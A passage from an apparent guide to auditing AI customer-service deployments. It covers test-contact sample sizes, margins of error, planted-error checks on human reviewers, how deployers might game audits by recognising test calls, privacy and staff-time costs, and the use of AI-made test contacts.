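With only 60 contacts, the failure rate could still be close to 5% even if every contact succeeds. A deployer that fails one contact in 20 has a roughly 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of getting through 60 without a failure. When no contacts fail, dividing 3 by the number of contacts gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate, so with no failures in 300, the rate is probably below 1%.

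Subgroups need their own samples. Suppose the auditor makes 60 contacts in English and 60 in Spanish, and 51 of the English contacts (85%) and 42 of the Spanish ones (70%) succeed. The 15-point gap has a margin of error of almost 15 points. Dividing 300 contacts among five languages, four issues and three times of day would leave five in each combination, too few to compare. It is better to choose two or three comparisons in advance and give each a few hundred contacts.

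Spreading test contacts evenly across the day can give the wrong overall success rate. Suppose 100 contacts each in the morning, afternoon and evening produce 90, 85 and 65 successes. The measured rate is 240 out of 300, or 80%. But if half of real customers ask for a human in the evening, 30% in the afternoon and 20% in the morning, their success rate is 76%.

The margin of 4.5 points holds only if one failure doesn't make another more likely. But a broken chat button can make every contact fail on the same day. If the auditor makes 30 contacts on each of ten days, and a tenth of the variation in results comes from differences between days, the 300 contacts provide only as much information as about 77 independent ones. The margin then doubles to about 9 points. Making 5 contacts a day for 60 days takes little more work and gives a much better estimate.

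### Testing the reviewers

A similar test works for human review, where the person affected never speaks to the reviewer. The auditor takes old cases whose correct answers are well established, attaches a wrong recommendation from the AI system to each, and puts them in the reviewers' normal queue. Airports do something like this with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener reacts.

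The planted errors should include obvious and subtle ones, such as a denied claim that clearly meets the rules, a file with another patient's scan, and a refusal based on income data from the wrong year. If reviewers catch the denied claim but never the wrong scan, they may not be opening the file. If they never catch the outdated income data, the file may not contain the information they need. ProPublica reported that Cigna doctors signed denials in batches, and reviewers who work that way would catch almost none of the planted errors.

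If reviewers catch 62 of 100 planted errors, their catch rate is 62%, give or take 9.5 points. Whether the review helps also depends on how often they change decisions that were right. If the AI system gets 400 of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, reviewers who catch 62% of the errors fix 248. If they also wrongly change more than 2.6% of the 9,600 correct decisions, they add more errors than they remove. Measuring a rate that small would take about a thousand planted correct cases. Rechecking a random sample of the decisions reviewers changed takes less work, because every decision they wrongly changed is among them.

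Planted errors must be rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for a target object. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If an auditor plants an error in every second case, reviewers will be far more alert than usual and will catch a larger share of errors than they normally do. At one planted error per 100 cases, a reviewer who handles 200 cases a day would see two planted errors a day, and a team of ten would see 100 in a five-day week.

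The deployer needs a separate step after the review to intercept every planted decision before it takes effect, so that no payment stops and no letter goes out. Reviewers should know that the tests exist but not which cases are tests. The deployer should use the results to assess the review arrangement rather than individual reviewers. If a whole team misses the same error, the likely cause is its workload or its software. A reviewer who fears punishment for a missed error may also start rejecting everything.

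### Gaming

A deployer that can recognise a test contact can give it special treatment. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only while they ran. A phone system could do much the same more easily. In its 2022 Medicare memo, CMS told plans that test calls would come from the area around Columbia, Maryland, and gave the area code for some of them. CMS was warning plans not to block calls by area code, but a plan could use the same information to move test calls to the front of the queue. Nothing in the memo suggests that any plan did so.

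Auditors can make testers harder to recognize by using ordinary phone numbers from many places and accounts with months of normal activity. They should also spread contacts throughout the year, because an organization that knows the test weeks can bring in extra staff for them. A regulator with access to the logs can compare the testers' results with those of real customers in the same hours. If 92% of testers got through and only 70% of customers did, the testers probably got special treatment or were unusually persistent.

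A company can also improve its score without recognising which calls are tests. If the audit measures only how quickly someone answers, the company can hire staff to answer immediately and put the caller back on hold. This is another reason to count a contact as successful only when the problem is fixed.

### Staff time and privacy

At 12 minutes each, 300 test contacts take up 60 hours of employees' time. A bank with thousands of agents will not notice, but at a small benefits office, every test call keeps a real claimant waiting. The auditor can limit contacts to a small share of weekly volume and end each one as soon as the result is clear. Nobody should test a crisis line with an invented emergency. The auditor can instead get the line's answer rates from its operator and agree with the operator on a few calls in which the caller immediately says it is a test.

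Reading real customers' chats raises harder problems, because people tell bots about debts and illnesses. The deployer can remove names and account numbers first, and the auditor can read the sample on the deployer's computers and take away only the counts. Automatic redaction misses things, so readers still need to be bound by confidentiality. Laws on recording calls vary by place. California, for example, requires everyone on a confidential call to consent to the recording. An auditor who doesn't get consent can have testers keep timed notes instead, though this makes a dispute like the one over the French call harder to settle.

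### Test contacts made by AI

Language models can now make the contacts at any hour and in dozens of languages, which would make large audits affordable. With 10,000 contacts at an 80% success rate, the margin of error shrinks to 0.8 percentage points. But a larger sample doesn't remove the bias that arises if the deployer treats AI callers differently from people. Its software may block AI callers as spam, or interpret their clear sentences more accurately than those of a tired customer. The auditor can check for this by having people make a few hundred of the same contacts and comparing the results.

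AI testers are best suited to tasks that come before a human answers, such as mapping menus, finding broken links and timing queues. They don't get bored or have other obligations, so their persistence doesn't show how many customers would give up. Once an employee answers, a human tester can take over, or the AI can say that the call is a test and hang up, so that employees don't spend their time talking to machines while customers wait.

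Public agencies are dealing with a surge of AI-written claims and complaints, and audits shouldn't add to it. A regulator could license auditors, cap the number of contacts each may make, and give them a secret code for every contact. The codes would be on file with the regulator before the audit, and auditors would reveal them to the deployer only afterwards. The deployer could not recognise the tests during the audit, but could later confirm that they came from a licensed auditor and remove them from its statistics.
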